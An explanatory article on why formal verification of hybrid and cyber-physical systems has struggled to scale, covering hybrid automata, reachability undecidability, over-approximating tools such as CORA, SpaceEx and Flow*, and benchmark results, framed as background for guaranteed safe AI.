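# Why formal verification of hybrid and cyber-physical systems struggled to scale, and what that means for guaranteed safe AI

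## What is a hybrid system, and what does it mean to prove one safe?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars, aircraft, insulin pumps, power grids and thermostats. Such machines are much older than the term, which *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) traces to Helen Gill, who coined it around 2006 at the US National Science Foundation.

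Errors in these machines can injure people, and engineers mostly look for the errors by testing. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists and control theorists have also tried to prove mathematically that a design can never reach a dangerous state, which is called formal verification. It needs a mathematical model of the machine, a precise statement of what must never happen, and a proof that connects the two. Researchers have built working tools for formal verification but have struggled to apply them to large systems. That record now matters outside engineering because proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would let an AI system act only with a proof of the same general kind.

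### Modes, equations and guards

A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines continuous change with sudden switches between modes. Physical quantities such as temperature, speed and blood glucose change smoothly, and differential equations describe them well. Software changes in jumps, as when a digital thermostat turns a heater on or off.

The standard model of a hybrid system is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* defines formally. It has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equations, and rules for switching between them. Each switch has a guard, the condition under which the automaton may take it, and can also have a reset, which gives some variables new values at that instant. In a model of a bouncing ball, for example, the guard for a bounce is that the height equals zero, and the reset replaces the velocity v with −cv,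 where c is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for lost energy.

A guard permits a switch without forcing it. To force one, the modeller adds a condition for staying in the mode, and the automaton has to leave before that condition fails. Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, in *HyTech*, a paper on an early verification tool, explain the difference with a thermostat, and a thermostat with numbers adapted from Henzinger's will serve here too. Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees and x' its rate of change in degrees per minute:

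- With the heater on, x' = 5 − 0.1x.
- With the heater off, x' = −0.1x.

At 20 degrees, the room warms at 3 degrees per minute with the heater on and cools at 2 degrees per minute with it off. The heater turns on when the temperature falls to 19 and turns off when it rises to 21. Switching the heater does not instantly change the temperature, so the system has no resets. The room starts at 20 degrees with the heater off.

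The thermostat also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. In this example, the specification is that the temperature must always stay between 18 and 22 degrees. Some specifications require extra variables in the model. Henzinger and colleagues consider the requirement that a heater run for less than two thirds of the first hour. Temperature alone cannot express this, so they add a clock for the elapsed time and a stopwatch that runs only while the heater is on.

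### Simulation and proof

Engineers usually check a design by simulating it. They pick a starting state and a pattern of outside disturbances, compute what follows, and look for anything bad, then repeat with another combination. There are infinitely many combinations, and the dangerous ones may be rare.

*Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Chen and Sankaranarayanan, illustrates this with a hybrid automaton that has four modes, three continuous variables, and a disturbance that can take any value between −0.25 and 0.25. In 5,000 simulations from random starting points in the first mode, only 6 reached the mode called m2. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 500 runs would have a slightly better than even chance of never seeing m2, and so of missing any fault in it. The example is small and artificial, but Chen and Sankaranarayanan also report encountering more realistic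 systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily. Engineers have better ways to choose simulations than random sampling, but failing to find a violation still doesn't prove that none exists.

A proof has to cover every behaviour of the system. The central idea is the reachable set, which contains all the states the system can get into from its allowed starting states. A state consists of the current mode and the current values of the variables. Maler's tutorial, *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014), compares computing the reachable set to running all the simulations side by side rather than one after another. The computation takes every state the system could be in and works out every state it could be in one step later.

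Given a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, a model of a hybrid system is safe up to a time limit if no behaviour leads from a starting state to an unsafe one within that limit. The limit can also be infinite, which makes it harder to determine whether the model is safe. No algorithm can determine this for every hybrid system, but people can often do so for a particular one.

The thermostat is an easy case if it switches instantly. The temperature starts at 20. While the heater is off, the temperature can only fall, because its rate of change, −0.1x, is negative for any temperature above zero, and at 19 the heater comes on. While the heater is on, the temperature can only rise, because its rate of change, 5 − 0.1x, is positive for any temperature below 50, and at 21 the heater goes off. So the temperature never leaves the range from 19 to 21, which lies inside the permitted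 range from 18 to 22. The same would be true if the room started at 19.3 or 20.8 degrees.

*Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, 2011) describes the general form of this argument. The prover looks for an inductive invariant, meaning a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the system preserves, and that implies the specification. For the thermostat, the property is "the temperature is between 19 and 21". The signs of the two rates were enough to prove it, without solving a differential equation.

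### Over-approximation and soundness

The thermostat's reachable set is simple enough to work out exactly. Most systems of interest are too complicated for that, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. Suppose a tool found that the temperature stays between 18.5 and 21.5. The true range is narrower, but since the wider one is within the specification, the true one must be too. If a cruder tool could only establish a range from 17.5 to 22.5, the result wouldn't show whether the thermostat meets the specification. The thermostat might really reach the temperatures outside the specification, or they might come from the roughness of the calculation.

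A method is sound if it never calls an unsafe model safe. Methods that over-approximate are sound, but they may fail to prove that a safe model is safe. When a proof fails, they also produce no concrete example of unsafe behaviour, as Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out, so an engineer may not know what to fix, or whether anything needs fixing.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan show both outcomes for an automated insulin controller for people with type 1 diabetes. Their model combines equations for the patient's glucose and insulin with a controller that switches between levels of insulin. The analysis proved that blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours with one version of the controller, but could not establish that bound for another. A doctor could not determine from the analysis alone whether the second version is dangerous.

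### What a delay does to the thermostat

The proof for the thermostat assumed that the heater goes off at the very moment the temperature reaches 21. In a real thermostat the sensor lags, the control program runs at intervals, and the relay takes time to move. Suppose that all this adds up to a delay of d minutes, during which the heater stays on. Solving the heater-on equation from a starting temperature of 21 gives the temperature at the end of the delay:

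x(d) = 50 − 29e^(−0.1d)

The 50 is the temperature at which the room would settle if the heater stayed on. The temperature reaches the upper limit of 22 when 29e^(−0.1d) = 28, so d = 10 ln(29/28), which is about 0.35 minutes, or 21 seconds. Any longer delay breaks the specification. With a delay of half a minute, the room peaks at about 22.4 degrees. The lower limit allows a longer delay, because the room loses heat more slowly than the heater supplies it. Cooling from 19 to 18 takes 10 ln(19/18) minutes, or about 32 seconds.

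Every step of the earlier proof was correct, but the model assumed zero delay, so its conclusion was false for a machine with a delay of half a minute.

De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin point out in *Almost ASAP Semantics* that no physical device can switch instantly, no matter how fast it is. They leave the reaction time as an unknown during the proof and compute the largest value for which the controller still meets its specification. Any hardware that reacts faster than that is also safe. For the thermostat, that value is the 0.35 minutes above. An engineer with a slower relay could change the controller instead. With a half-minute delay, turning the heater off at 20.5 degrees keeps the peak just under 22.

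Repairs are not always this easy. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays*, models a ball that bounces on the floor below a paddle, which must knock the ball back down before it passes a height of 5. He first proves that a controller is safe if it reacts whenever a rising ball is between heights 4 and 5. Then he makes the model more realistic by guaranteeing only that the controller will run at least once per second. The ball can then be at height 3 at one check and height 6 at the next, so the controller never moves the paddle.

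Platzer's first repair makes the paddle strike whenever the ball would be above 5 one second later. This fails because the ball can go above 5 and come back down within the second. The second repair also checks how high the ball's speed could carry it, but it misses a very fast ball that is touching the floor, because the program handles the bounce and skips the paddle. The third is provably safe but not very useful, because the paddle may strike while the ball is still far below the limit. Only the fourth repair is both safe and reasonable. Platzer stages these mistakes for students, but a designer could easily make them, and trying to prove each version safe is a good way to find them.

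### The model and the machine

Delay is one case of a general problem. Lee argues that any definitive statement about a system's safety is a statement about a model of the system, an idea he credits to the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz. He still sees value in models because engineers often build a machine to fit its model, and sometimes the fit is extremely good. Digital chips, for example, perform the same logical function billions of times per second for years without departing from their models.

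The physical side of a cyber-physical system is less likely to match its model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) lists several reasons: parts fail, sensors give uncertain readings, disturbances affect the actuators, and modellers simplify the physics or assume too much about how others nearby will behave. The arithmetic also differs, since a model uses real numbers and a processor rounds them. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues) presents a method for extending a proof from real numbers to the processor's rounded arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer write that the proof applies to the machine only if the machine fits the model.

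Adding sensor noise and a worn relay to the thermostat model would bring it closer to the real device, but would also make it harder to prove safe. Mitsch and Platzer note that proofs are often easier to obtain for simpler models, and that a result about a simple model is more helpful than a failed attempt on a complex one.

A model can also make the proof too easy by assuming what is to be proved. Mitsch's *Events and Delay* describes a controller that is supposed to stop a moving point before it reaches a maximum position, but simply sets the speed to 1,000. The controller is unsafe, yet the safety claim is provable because the model includes a condition that the position never exceeds the maximum. Henzinger's original thermostat could be misused in the same way. There, 18 and 22 degrees are conditions for staying in a mode, so a "proof" that the temperature stays between them would only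 repeat an assumption.

### Five jobs

Proving a machine safe therefore involves several jobs, which call for different skills and can fail separately.

1. Writing the model. For the thermostat, this means choosing the equations, the guards and the delay. A mistake here can undo a perfect proof, as the half-minute relay did.

2. Writing the specification. Somebody had to decide that 18 to 22 degrees was the right range. If the room stores a medicine that spoils at 21.5, the proof is what Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, calls a "right answer to wrong question".

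3. Finding the proof. For the thermostat, it was enough to spot that the temperature stays between 19 and 21. For larger systems, this is where most of the computing time and much of the mathematical ingenuity goes.

4. Checking the proof. Long proofs can contain errors, and so can the software that produces them. The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a separate checker, itself proved correct, for proofs from KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. A checker of this kind does not need to know how anyone found the proof.

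5. Keeping the proof valid as the machine changes. Suppose the owner of the thermostat installs a heater twice as powerful, so that the 5 in the equation becomes 10. The longest safe delay drops from 21 seconds to less than 8, and a relay that used to be fast enough may no longer be. Mitsch and Platzer's answer to changes like this is a monitor that compares the running machine with the model and starts a safe fallback action when the two stop agreeing. They can guarantee that the fallback works only if there is a known limit on how far the machine's behaviour can stray from the model.

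## Why can no algorithm decide safety for all hybrid systems?

The founders of the field hoped that a computer could find the proofs. In the early 1990s, control theorists had good tools for continuous systems, and computer scientists had them for discrete systems such as digital circuits. Asarin and Dang (2019), in *Reachability in Hybrid Systems*, recall that both groups expected the combination to have a huge effect on industry. Their talk commemorates Oded Maler, who set out with Amir Pnueli to verify hybrid systems, starting from simple models and "ending at planes and cars".

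An earlier success with timed automata encouraged researchers. A timed automaton is a hybrid automaton whose only continuous variables are clocks, which all run at the same rate. Although clocks can take infinitely many values, Alur and Dill had found an algorithm that determines whether a timed automaton can reach a given state. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, whatever the input. Reachability was therefore decidable for timed automata, and the next step was to let variables change at other rates.

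### Spirals in the plane

Maler and Pnueli began with piecewise-constant systems. Straight boundaries divide the space of possible states into finitely many regions, and within each region the state moves in a fixed direction at a fixed speed. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli motivate such models in *Reachability Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives* with a network of water tanks, where each combination of open and closed valves fills or drains each tank at a constant rate. The state's path, or trajectory, is a series of straight segments, and a computer can calculate each one exactly.

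Even an exact simulation has to stop at some point, though, and the state might reach a given target soon after that. In 1993, Maler and Pnueli found a way to decide whether the state ever reaches the target in systems with two variables, whose states are points in a plane.

Their argument depends on the fact that a trajectory in the plane cannot cross itself, because the system allows only one direction of motion at each point. Suppose a trajectory crosses a boundary edge, loops around and crosses the same edge again further to the right. The loop and the stretch of edge between the two crossings form a closed curve. *Mortality and Edge-to-Edge Reachability are Decidable on Surfaces* (de Oliveira Oliveira and Tveretina, 2022) explains that the proof relies on the Jordan curve theorem, under which such a curve divides the plane into an inside and an outside, and any path between them has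 to cross it. The trajectory cannot cross its own earlier path, and it can cross the stretch of edge only in the same direction as before, which is the wrong direction for getting back. So if it meets that edge again, it must do so further to the right.

Every repeating trajectory is therefore a spiral, and once it abandons an edge, it never returns to that edge. Since there are finitely many edges, a trajectory that goes on forever must eventually keep repeating the same sequence of edges.

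If the trajectory crosses an edge at position λ, one lap later it crosses at Aλ + B, where the constants A and B depend on the directions in the regions. If A is 1/2, B is 1 and the first crossing is at 0, the next crossings are at 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2 without reaching it. For a target at 3, the algorithm can answer "no" at once, although the trajectory never stops. For a target at 1.8, it simulates until the crossings have passed the target, then answers "no". For a target at 1.75, it answers "yes".

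In three dimensions, one stretch of a trajectory can pass over another like a road on a bridge, so a loop no longer encloses anything. Asarin and Dang recount that Asarin answered "no, no, no" when Maler wanted to extend the algorithm to three dimensions and beyond.

### A computer made of straight lines

Asarin and Maler proved in *On some Relations between Dynamical Systems and Transition Systems* that a piecewise-constant system in three dimensions can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory. They give a simplified version of the construction in *Achilles and the Tortoise Climbing Up the Arithmetical Hierarchy*.

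It starts with a stack, a form of memory that works like a pile of plates. A program can push a symbol onto the top or pop the top symbol off. If the symbols are 0s and 1s, and s₁ is the top one, a single number can represent the whole stack:

r = s₁/2 + s₂/4 + s₃/8 + …

Pushing a symbol v changes r to (r + v)/2, and popping v changes r to 2r − v. For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 has r = 0.625. Pushing another 1 gives 0.8125, which represents 1, 1, 0, 1, and popping it gives 0.625 again. The top symbol is 1 if r is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The stack can be as tall as the program needs, because r can have any number of digits.

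The motion of the state now has to carry out this arithmetic. To push a 0, a state that enters a strip of height 1 from below at horizontal position r must leave the top at r/2. This takes two regions, separated by the line y = 1 − x/2. Below the line the state moves straight up, and above it the state moves up and to the left at 45 degrees. A state that enters at 0.6 meets the line at height 0.7, moves 0.3 up and 0.3 left, and leaves at 0.3. Similar arrangements push a 1 or pop a symbol. The one for popping has two exits, one for each symbol, so that the program can branch on the symbol popped.

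Each instruction of the program gets its own arrangement of regions, and further regions carry the state from the exit of one instruction to the entrance of the next. These connecting regions use the third dimension to pass over one another. Three dimensions are enough for a program with one stack, but a Turing machine needs two stacks, one for the memory on each side of its current position. The second stack requires a second number, which brings the construction to four dimensions, and Asarin and Maler needed additional tricks to fit it into three.

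The program stops exactly when the state reaches a particular point. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such systems would therefore also decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. So reachability is undecidable in three dimensions, even though all the motion is in straight lines. Chen and Sankaranarayanan note that reachability is also undecidable for nonlinear systems with a single mode, so differential equations can make it undecidable without any switching.

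Asarin and Maler later built systems that repeat a computation, each time at half the size and twice the speed, and so switch infinitely many times in a finite period, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. With enough dimensions, such a system can solve problems even harder than determining whether a program stops. No physical machine could do this, but in a model, a limit on time does not by itself limit the number of switches.

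### The decidable exceptions

Some classes of hybrid automata between clocks and Turing machines are still decidable. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, studied rectangular automata, in which the rate of each variable can be anything within a fixed interval. Their example is a tank whose water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with a valve in one position, and rises by 1 to 3 with the valve in the other. They proved reachability decidable under two restrictions:

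- The model never compares two variables that have different intervals of rates.
- Whenever a variable's interval changes, the variable gets a new value that does not depend on the old one. An automaton that does this is called initialised.

Their algorithm translates a rectangular automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks, which existing methods can analyse. If the modeller drops either restriction, reachability becomes undecidable. It also becomes undecidable if the modeller adds even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to an ordinary timed automaton.

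The second restriction helps because each reset erases information, so a variable is harder to use as unlimited memory. But physical quantities keep their values. Turning a valve changes how fast a tank fills but not how much water is already in it, and a car that starts to brake still has the speed it had a moment before.

The thermostat from the previous section is an exception. Its heater comes on at exactly 19 degrees, so a reset to 19 would change nothing. Its rate of warming depends on the temperature, but a modeller could replace it with the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 degrees per minute, which covers every temperature from 19 to 21. But if the heater also warmed a second room, that room could be at any of several temperatures when the heater came on, and the model would have to discard the actual one. *Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Doyen, Frehse and colleagues, 2018) describes another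 decidable case, in which the discrete and continuous parts are completely independent. That excludes most controllers, whose purpose is to react to the physical process. Chen and Sankaranarayanan likewise write that the systems people want to verify often fall outside the decidable classes.

### The turn to approximate answers

One response was to accept algorithms that might not stop. *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, presented two such procedures for systems whose variables change at constant rates, and the tool HyTech implemented the idea. HyTech stores sets of states as polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. It computes the states reachable in one step, then in two, and so on until a step adds no new states.

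Kowalewski's *Hybrid Systems in Process Control* gives a small example in which that never happens. The variable x starts at 0, and y starts somewhere between 0 and 25. In the first mode, x grows at a rate of 1 and y at a rate of 2. When y reaches 100, it drops to 0 and the system enters the second mode, where x grows at a rate of 2 and y at a rate of 1. When x reaches 100, it drops to 0 and the first mode begins again. At that moment y is between 25 and 31.25. After another round it is between 31.25 and about 32.8. Each round adds a new, smaller range closer to 33⅓, without end.

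An approximate bound on y solves this problem. Suppose we guess that y is always between 0 and 34 when the first mode begins. From any value in that range, one round brings y to between 25 and 33.5, which is still in the range. The guess is therefore an inductive invariant, and proving it requires checking only one round instead of infinitely many. The upper limit of 34 is slightly too high, but this matters only if the specification has a limit between 33⅓ and 34.

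Maler and colleagues reached a similar view. Asarin and colleagues conclude that they had been asking the wrong questions, out of habits formed by working on discrete systems, and should ask approximate questions about systems with real differential equations. Researchers first replaced the differential equations with clocks or constant rates, but according to Asarin and Dang the resulting models were too large. Newer tools over-approximated the solutions of the equations themselves. CheckMate, by Chutinan and Krogh, did so with convex polyhedra. d/dt, by Asarin, Bournez, Dang and Maler, handled linear differential equations. According to *Approximate reachability analysis of piecewise-linear dynamical systems*, its errors built up much more slowly than those of earlier methods.

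Meanwhile, the first conference on Hybrid Systems: Computation and Control (HSCC) took place in Berkeley in April 1998. Its proceedings, *Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Sastry, 1998), contain 27 papers chosen from 55 submissions, and the programme in dblp's *HSCC 1998* includes two on car engines and powertrains. Europe had joint projects such as Verification of Hybrid Systems (VHS), Control and Computation, and PROSYD. Kowalewski describes a VHS test case in which the cooling of a chemical evaporator fails. The controller has to turn off the heating before the pressure gets too high, but not so early that the contents crystallise and ruin the batch.

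### How much does undecidability explain?

Undecidability explains why nobody can build a tool that answers every question about every hybrid system. It explains much less well why industry made little use of the tools that did exist. Some companies adopted software verification even though it faces the same barrier, since Turing's theorem is about computer programs. Kowalewski, who had moved from a university to Bosch, reported applications of formal methods to integrated circuits, communication protocols, and embedded controllers for aircraft and cars, but hardly any in the process industries.

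Kowalewski mostly blames other things for that gap. Many engineers had never heard of the methods, and those who had were likely to find the notation hard to understand. Building the models took a huge effort, and the tools performed poorly. A chip company can spread the cost of verification over a mass product, but a control program usually serves only one plant or a few similar ones. A decision algorithm would have had to be fast and easy to use to remove any of these obstacles.

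The undecidability proofs also rely on behaviour that real machines do not have. In Asarin and Maler's construction, a stack of 1,000 symbols requires a position accurate to about one part in 10³⁰¹, so the slightest vibration would scramble the stack. Adding some noise to the model makes reachability decidable in a few cases, but Doyen and colleagues report that the undecidability of rectangular automata mostly survives small perturbations.

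Another partial way around undecidability is to check safety only up to a time limit. Chen and Sankaranarayanan point out that a finite period is often enough, because any failure would show up within it or because the model is not valid beyond it. Reachability within a time limit is still undecidable for rectangular automata in general, though it becomes decidable if each variable only ever rises or only ever falls. Doyen and colleagues note that even approximate answers can be impossible to compute without further assumptions about the system. But these results cover whole classes of systems, including ones designed to behave like computers, and a tool that fails on those may still work on a brake controller.

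For a brake controller, the amount of computation is usually a more serious worry. HyTech can calculate each step exactly, but Kowalewski reports that its integers often overflowed the available memory and that the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of continuous variables. Doyen and colleagues trace this growth to the polyhedra. Some operations are efficient only on a list of a polyhedron's faces and others only on a list of its corners, so the tool has to convert between the two. A cube has 6 faces and 8 corners, while its equivalent in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and more than a million corners.

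Differential equations make hybrid systems harder to verify than ordinary software. A computer can often calculate exactly what one instruction does to a set of values. But Doyen and colleagues write that when rates of change depend on the state, even in simple linear equations, only approximate methods are known for computing how a set of states changes over time. Rougher approximations are faster to compute but make a proof more likely to fail.

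## How do reachability tools work, and how large a system can they handle?

A reachability tool computes an over-approximation of the reachable set and checks whether it contains an unsafe state. Most tools use set propagation. They find a set that covers every state the system could be in during a short time step, work out where those states could go in the next step, and repeat until the time limit. The result is a flowpipe, a chain of sets that together contain every state the system could reach up to that limit.

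The size of system a tool can handle depends mostly on the system's equations. Researchers have analysed a linear system with a billion variables, but a system with ten variables can be difficult if its equations are nonlinear.

### Moving a set forward in time

In a linear system, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables, possibly with a disturbance added. If x is the list of variables and the matrix A contains the weights, then x' = Ax when there is no disturbance. The thermostat's cooling equation, x' = −0.1x, is a linear system with one variable.

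Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the basic step for linear systems as

Ω(i) = e^(Aδ) Ω(i−1) ⊕ V

- δ is the length of a time step.
- Ω(i) is a set that covers every state the system can be in between time iδ and time (i+1)δ, and Ω(i−1) does the same for the step before.
- e^(Aδ), the matrix exponential, is the matrix that turns any state into the state δ later if there are no disturbances.
- V is a set that covers all the changes disturbances can make during one step.
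- ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other.

For the thermostat, A is the number −0.1. With a step of 0.1 minutes, e^(Aδ) is about 0.99. Suppose draughts and sunshine can change the rate of cooling by up to 0.2 degrees per minute in either direction, so V is the range from −0.02 to 0.02. If the room starts at 20 degrees, it stays between 19.78 and 20 during the first step, and that range is Ω(0). Multiplying it by 0.99 and adding V gives Ω(1), which runs from about 19.56 to 19.82.

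The step is simple because the system is linear. The same matrix, e^(Aδ), moves every state, so the tool can compute it once and reuse it at every step. Flat faces also stay flat, and a convex set, meaning one without dents or holes, stays convex.

### Zonotopes and support functions

The amount of computation each step takes depends on how the tool stores its sets. HyTech's polyhedra take too much computation as the number of variables grows. Later tools mostly use zonotopes or support functions, which make both operations in the formula fast to compute.

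A zonotope is a set defined by a centre and a list of arrows called generators. Each point in the set is the centre plus some multiple, between −1 and 1, of each generator. A rectangle has two generators, one for half its width and one for half its height, and a box in 20 dimensions has 20. To apply e^(Aδ), the tool multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To add V, it adds the two centres and joins the two lists. The list grows with every step, so the tool eventually replaces some generators with fewer, slightly larger ones.

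A support function gives the distance that a set extends in any chosen direction. If h(i, d) is the largest value of d·x for any state x in Ω(i), then

h(i, d) = h(i−1, Md) + h(V, d)

where M is the transpose of e^(Aδ) and h(V, d) is the same measure for V. If the specification limits the temperature of just one room in a large building, the tool can follow that one direction and ignore the rest of the shape. SpaceEx, a widely known tool for linear hybrid systems, uses support functions. CORA, a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, relies heavily on zonotopes, and the open-source JuliaReach offers both.

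### How small errors become large ones

A poor choice of shape can ruin the analysis even when each step adds only a little error. Suppose a tool stores every set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, and the system is x' = y, y' = −x, which moves every state in a circle around the origin. If each step is a 45-degree turn, a square box stands on one corner after the first step, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 (about 1.41) times as wide. The next step turns this larger box, including the corners that the system cannot reach, so the tool has to enlarge it by √2 again. After 20 steps, the box is 1,024 times as wide as the true set, which has stayed the same size.

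Shorter steps make this worse. If the tool covers the same 45 degrees in ten turns of 4.5 degrees, the box becomes 2.07 times as wide instead of 1.41, because the tool puts a new box around the set ten times instead of once. Zonotopes avoid this growth for this system because their generators turn with the set.

### Why guards are harder

When a flowpipe reaches a guard, the tool must find the part of each set that satisfies the guard, apply any reset, and start a new flowpipe in the next mode. But cutting a zonotope with a flat surface usually leaves a piece that is not a zonotope, so the tool must enclose it in a new zonotope, which adds error. Polyhedra are easy to cut, but other operations on them take a lot of computation. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, no known representation performs all the required operations efficiently.

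Timing adds to the difficulty because some states reach the guard earlier than others. The flowpipe may touch the guard during, say, ten consecutive steps, producing ten sets. If the tool follows each set separately and each splits into ten again at every later switch, there are 100,000 sets after five switches. Merging the ten sets into one avoids this growth, but the merged set also contains the states in the gaps between them.

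The 2026 results of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, show the effect. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes a four-variable linear model of a spacecraft that is approaching another and may have to abort. If the abort happens exactly 120 minutes after the start, CORA proves the manoeuvre safe in 11 seconds and JuliaReach in about 1 second. If it can happen at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA needs 239 seconds and JuliaReach has no result.

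Switches are much easier to handle when a clock triggers them, because then all the states switch at nearly the same moment. Another problem in the competition is a car brake whose controller switches 1,001 times. JuliaReach solved the basic version in 0.1 seconds and CORA in 23 seconds.

### Nonlinear equations

An equation is nonlinear if it contains, for example, a product of two variables or the sine of an angle. Most realistic models of cars, aircraft and the human body are nonlinear. No single matrix maps every state of such a system forward in time, and a convex set of states can bend into a banana shape, which zonotopes and support functions describe badly.

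One response is conservative linearisation, which replaces the equation with a linear one plus an allowance for the error. Take x' = x² with x between 0.9 and 1.1. The line 2x − 1 touches the curve x² at x = 1, and in this range the curve is at most 0.01 above the line. The tool can therefore analyse x' = 2x − 1 + u, where u is a disturbance that can take any value from 0 to 0.01. Every behaviour of the original equation is also a behaviour of the new one, so the method is sound. When the set leaves this range, the tool chooses a new line.

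The allowance grows quickly with the size of the set. If x can be anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2, u has to go up to 0.04, which is four times as high for a range twice as wide. A larger allowance makes the next set larger, which then needs an even larger allowance, and the flowpipe can grow out of control. Tools can prevent this by splitting the starting set and analysing each piece separately, but halving the range of each of ten variables produces 1,024 pieces.

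Taylor models, which Berz and Makino developed, are another response. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For x' = x² with a starting value a between 0.9 and 1.1, the value at any time t up to 0.1 is

x(t) = a + a²t + a³t² + r, with r between 0 and 0.0017

The polynomial maps each starting value to a later value, and it can describe curved sets. To find a valid interval, the tool guesses one, substitutes the whole expression into the differential equation and integrates. If the result lies within the guess, the guess is valid. Otherwise the tool tries a wider interval or a shorter step.

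Flow*, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan helped develop, uses Taylor models for both continuous motion and guard crossings. The polynomials require a lot of computation for larger systems, since one of degree 5 in ten variables can have 3,003 terms. Chen and Sankaranarayanan also warn that users must choose the time step, the polynomial degree, how to merge sets and much else, and that running times and errors vary vastly with these choices. They consider the methods for linear hybrid systems mature but do not say the same of those for nonlinear systems.

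### The Hamilton–Jacobi method

Set propagation follows the states forward in time under a given controller. The Hamilton–Jacobi method, which Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry introduced for hybrid systems, instead finds all the states from which some controller could keep the system safe. It treats safety as a game in which the controller acts to keep the state out of the unsafe set and the disturbance acts to push it in.

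Let φ(x, t) be the smallest distance from the unsafe set between time t and the time limit if the system is in state x at time t and both players make their best moves. Inside the unsafe set, the distance counts as negative. A state is safe if φ is positive. At the time limit, φ is simply the distance from the unsafe set, and a computer can work backwards from there with the equation

∂φ/∂t + min(0, max_u min_w ∇φ · f(x, u, w)) = 0

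Here u is the controller's action, w is the disturbance, f gives the rate of change of the state, and ∇φ points in the direction in which φ increases fastest. The max–min term is the rate at which the safety margin changes when the controller acts optimally against the worst-case disturbance. Taking the minimum with 0 ensures that a later recovery cannot cancel out an earlier violation.

The method handles nonlinear systems and sets of any shape, and the solution also gives the controller's best action in each state. But computers usually solve the equation on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a system with three variables needs 10⁶ cells, or 8 megabytes at 8 bytes per cell. A system with ten variables needs 10²⁰ cells, or 800 million terabytes.

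### From a billion variables to tens

Chen and Sankaranarayanan report that set propagation can handle linear systems with more than a billion variables, linear hybrid systems with hundreds, and nonlinear systems with tens. The billion-variable figure comes from a favourable case.

Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, analysed heat spreading through a solid block. They divided the block into a mesh of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 points and made the temperature at each point a variable. One region starts at an unknown temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, everything else starts at 0, and the aim is to find the highest temperature that the centre can reach. Four features of the problem made the analysis possible:

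- The matrix is sparse, meaning that nearly all its entries are zero. Each temperature depends directly only on itself and its six neighbours, so a row of A generally has 7 non-zero entries out of a billion. Storing these takes 56 gigabytes. Storing every entry would take 8 million terabytes.
- Only one number is unknown at the start. If the warm region starts 10% warmer, every later temperature is also 10% higher, so one very accurate simulation covers the whole range.
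- The specification concerns only one point of the block.
- The model has no switches and no disturbances.

Even so, the simulation needed two more tricks. To save time, Bak and colleagues replaced the billion-row matrix with a much smaller one that has nearly the same effect on the particular starting state. The usual way of computing the smaller matrix would have taken 46 terabytes of memory, so they changed the algorithm to keep only the part of each intermediate result needed to check the specification. The paper gives the running time as about 13 hours in one place and about 30 in another.

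The result is also slightly weaker than a proof covering every moment. Bak and colleagues checked the temperature at 1,000 separate instants and used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. A violation could in principle fall between two instants or within the rounding error, although this is unlikely to matter for something as slow as heat. They chose this approach because methods that guarantee bounds on every rounding error would have been infeasible at this scale. In the 2026 competition, CORA also covered the time between instants and solved the same heat problem with 125,000 variables in 20 minutes. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach solved the version with a million variables.

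Bak and colleagues also compared several tools on copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. SpaceEx handled 20 copies, or 560 variables, in 17 minutes. Hylaa, which combines simulations of a linear system to compute its reachable states, handled 2,212 variables in 42 minutes. Their new method reached 76 million variables in 79 minutes. But the helicopters do not affect one another, and the specification concerns only an average over all of them. Flow* could not analyse even one helicopter because its starting state was too uncertain. So the number of variables is only a rough measure of difficulty, and a small model can be harder than a huge one if its starting set is large.

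### Decomposition and symmetry

Sparsity makes large systems manageable, and so can dividing them into parts. Chen and Sankaranarayanan give the example of a vehicle with four variables: heading, speed and two position coordinates. The controller sets the turning rate and the acceleration at the start of each time step and then holds them constant. Within a step, the heading and the speed do not depend on the position or on each other, so the tool can solve four one-variable problems instead of one four-variable problem. It first computes the ranges of the heading and the speed, then uses them to compute the range of each coordinate.

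This kind of decomposition also helps the Hamilton–Jacobi method. With 100 points per variable, a single grid over all four variables has 100 million cells. Two grids that each cover heading, speed and one of the two position coordinates have 2 million cells in total.

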